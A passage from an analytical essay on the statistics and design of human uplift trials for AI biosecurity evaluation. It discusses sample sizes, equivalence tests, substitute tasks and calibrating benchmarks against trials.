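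The proposal is sensible, but a trial of the same size twice a year would detect only large changes. About 80 people per group would be enough to detect a 15-point gain, which Righetti gives as an example of a result that would matter. After seeing the 2025 results, however, forecasters expected 7% of people with models to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the control group stayed at 6.6%, a trial with 77 people per group would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting even the 2030 difference. Repeated trials could therefore find no significant difference while the effect of having models grew steadily.

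Righetti also mentions a "continuous" trial that recruits new people as new models come out. Each intake would have its own control group, and researchers could combine the intakes to detect changes too slow to show up in any single trial. This may be the best answer to the delay, but it needs a permanent staff. He thinks staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, because the completed trial took four people more than a year, while its $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks. LAB-Bench, one of these benchmarks, cost $2.9 million by his figures, and models now beat most such benchmarks within months.

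His final lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because effective filters take months to develop. Waiting for a trial's result then does less harm, since companies can use it to decide when to switch on or tighten safeguards they already have.

### A proposed standard for harmful uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to report uplift routinely. They also want national AI institutes to review study plans before data collection and keep secure records of the results.

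They give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 76 people per group to detect a fivefold gain with the 95% power they use. The eight-week trial had almost exactly that many per group, so it was large enough by that standard. Its result rules out a fivefold gain, since the interval for the risk ratio ends at 2.62, but does not rule out a doubling, which at a 5% baseline would mean five more successes per hundred people.

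A fixed ratio also becomes harder to reach as trials get longer and more of the control group succeeds. Anthropic's threshold of 5 was out of reach once its control group had scored 25%, because even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. A model would then look safer in a longer trial just because the control group did better. Developers could avoid this by setting a second threshold in percentage points.

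Their advice on non-significant results is more useful. They ask researchers to run equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a limit set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference". If the true success rate were 5% in both groups, researchers would need about 325 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that AI changes that rate by less than five percentage points, so claims of safety would need large trials too.

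Researchers cannot ethically test the most harmful tasks, so Vaccaro and colleagues also propose substituting harmless tasks that are similar enough. They would describe every task by 18 features, such as complexity, expertise and time horizon, and use these to calculate how similar a harmless task is to a dangerous one.

The paper presents this method as an illustration, and it needs a lot of work. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the harmless task is a valid substitute, but a similarity of zero still gives a 68% chance. The required accuracy also changes within the paper. The main text requires the harmless task to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on other tasks, while the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. Checking the method directly would mean measuring uplift on the dangerous tasks,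 so researchers could only check it on pairs of harmless tasks and assume that the pattern holds for dangerous ones.

### Calibrating quick tests against a few long trials

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict uplift for models released between trials. A regression on past trials would estimate how much weight to give each benchmark, and developers would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold.

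The difficulty is that too few trials have been run. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a benchmark's scores and uplift with 80% power takes about 29 pairs of a score and a trial result. At two trials a year with one model each, collecting those pairs would take more than 14 years.

Each trial could supply more pairs of model score and measured uplift if the organisers randomly assigned people to an older, an intermediate or a current model. If they measured uplift on five tasks, one trial would yield 15 pairs. The pairs would not be fully independent, and each would be noisier because fewer people would use each model. But this design would show whether higher scores go with more uplift when the tasks, participants and grading stay the same, which comparisons between today's trials cannot show.

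Researchers could also build the quick tests into the long trial. Before it begins, they would ask each model single questions about every step, then have some participants do one-session versions of the same steps. After the trial, they could see which quick result best predicted where people succeeded or got stuck. A single correction factor for the quick results is unlikely to work, because the gap between novices and models varied so much from test to test in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

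Some benchmarks would need changes before they could be used in a longer study. The simulator in *BenchBench-Cloning* reports only the first error that blocks a plan, so its results cannot show whether the later steps would have worked. A person in a laboratory who fixed that error would then face any later ones, so a test meant to predict weeks of work has to count those too. *BenchBench-Cloning* also suggests carrying out the experiments that models design, which would show how often plans that pass the simulator work in the laboratory.

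Even a well-calibrated quick test would predict only the result of a trial, and estimating real harm from a trial still takes judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with models finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, from 0.3% to 0.7%.
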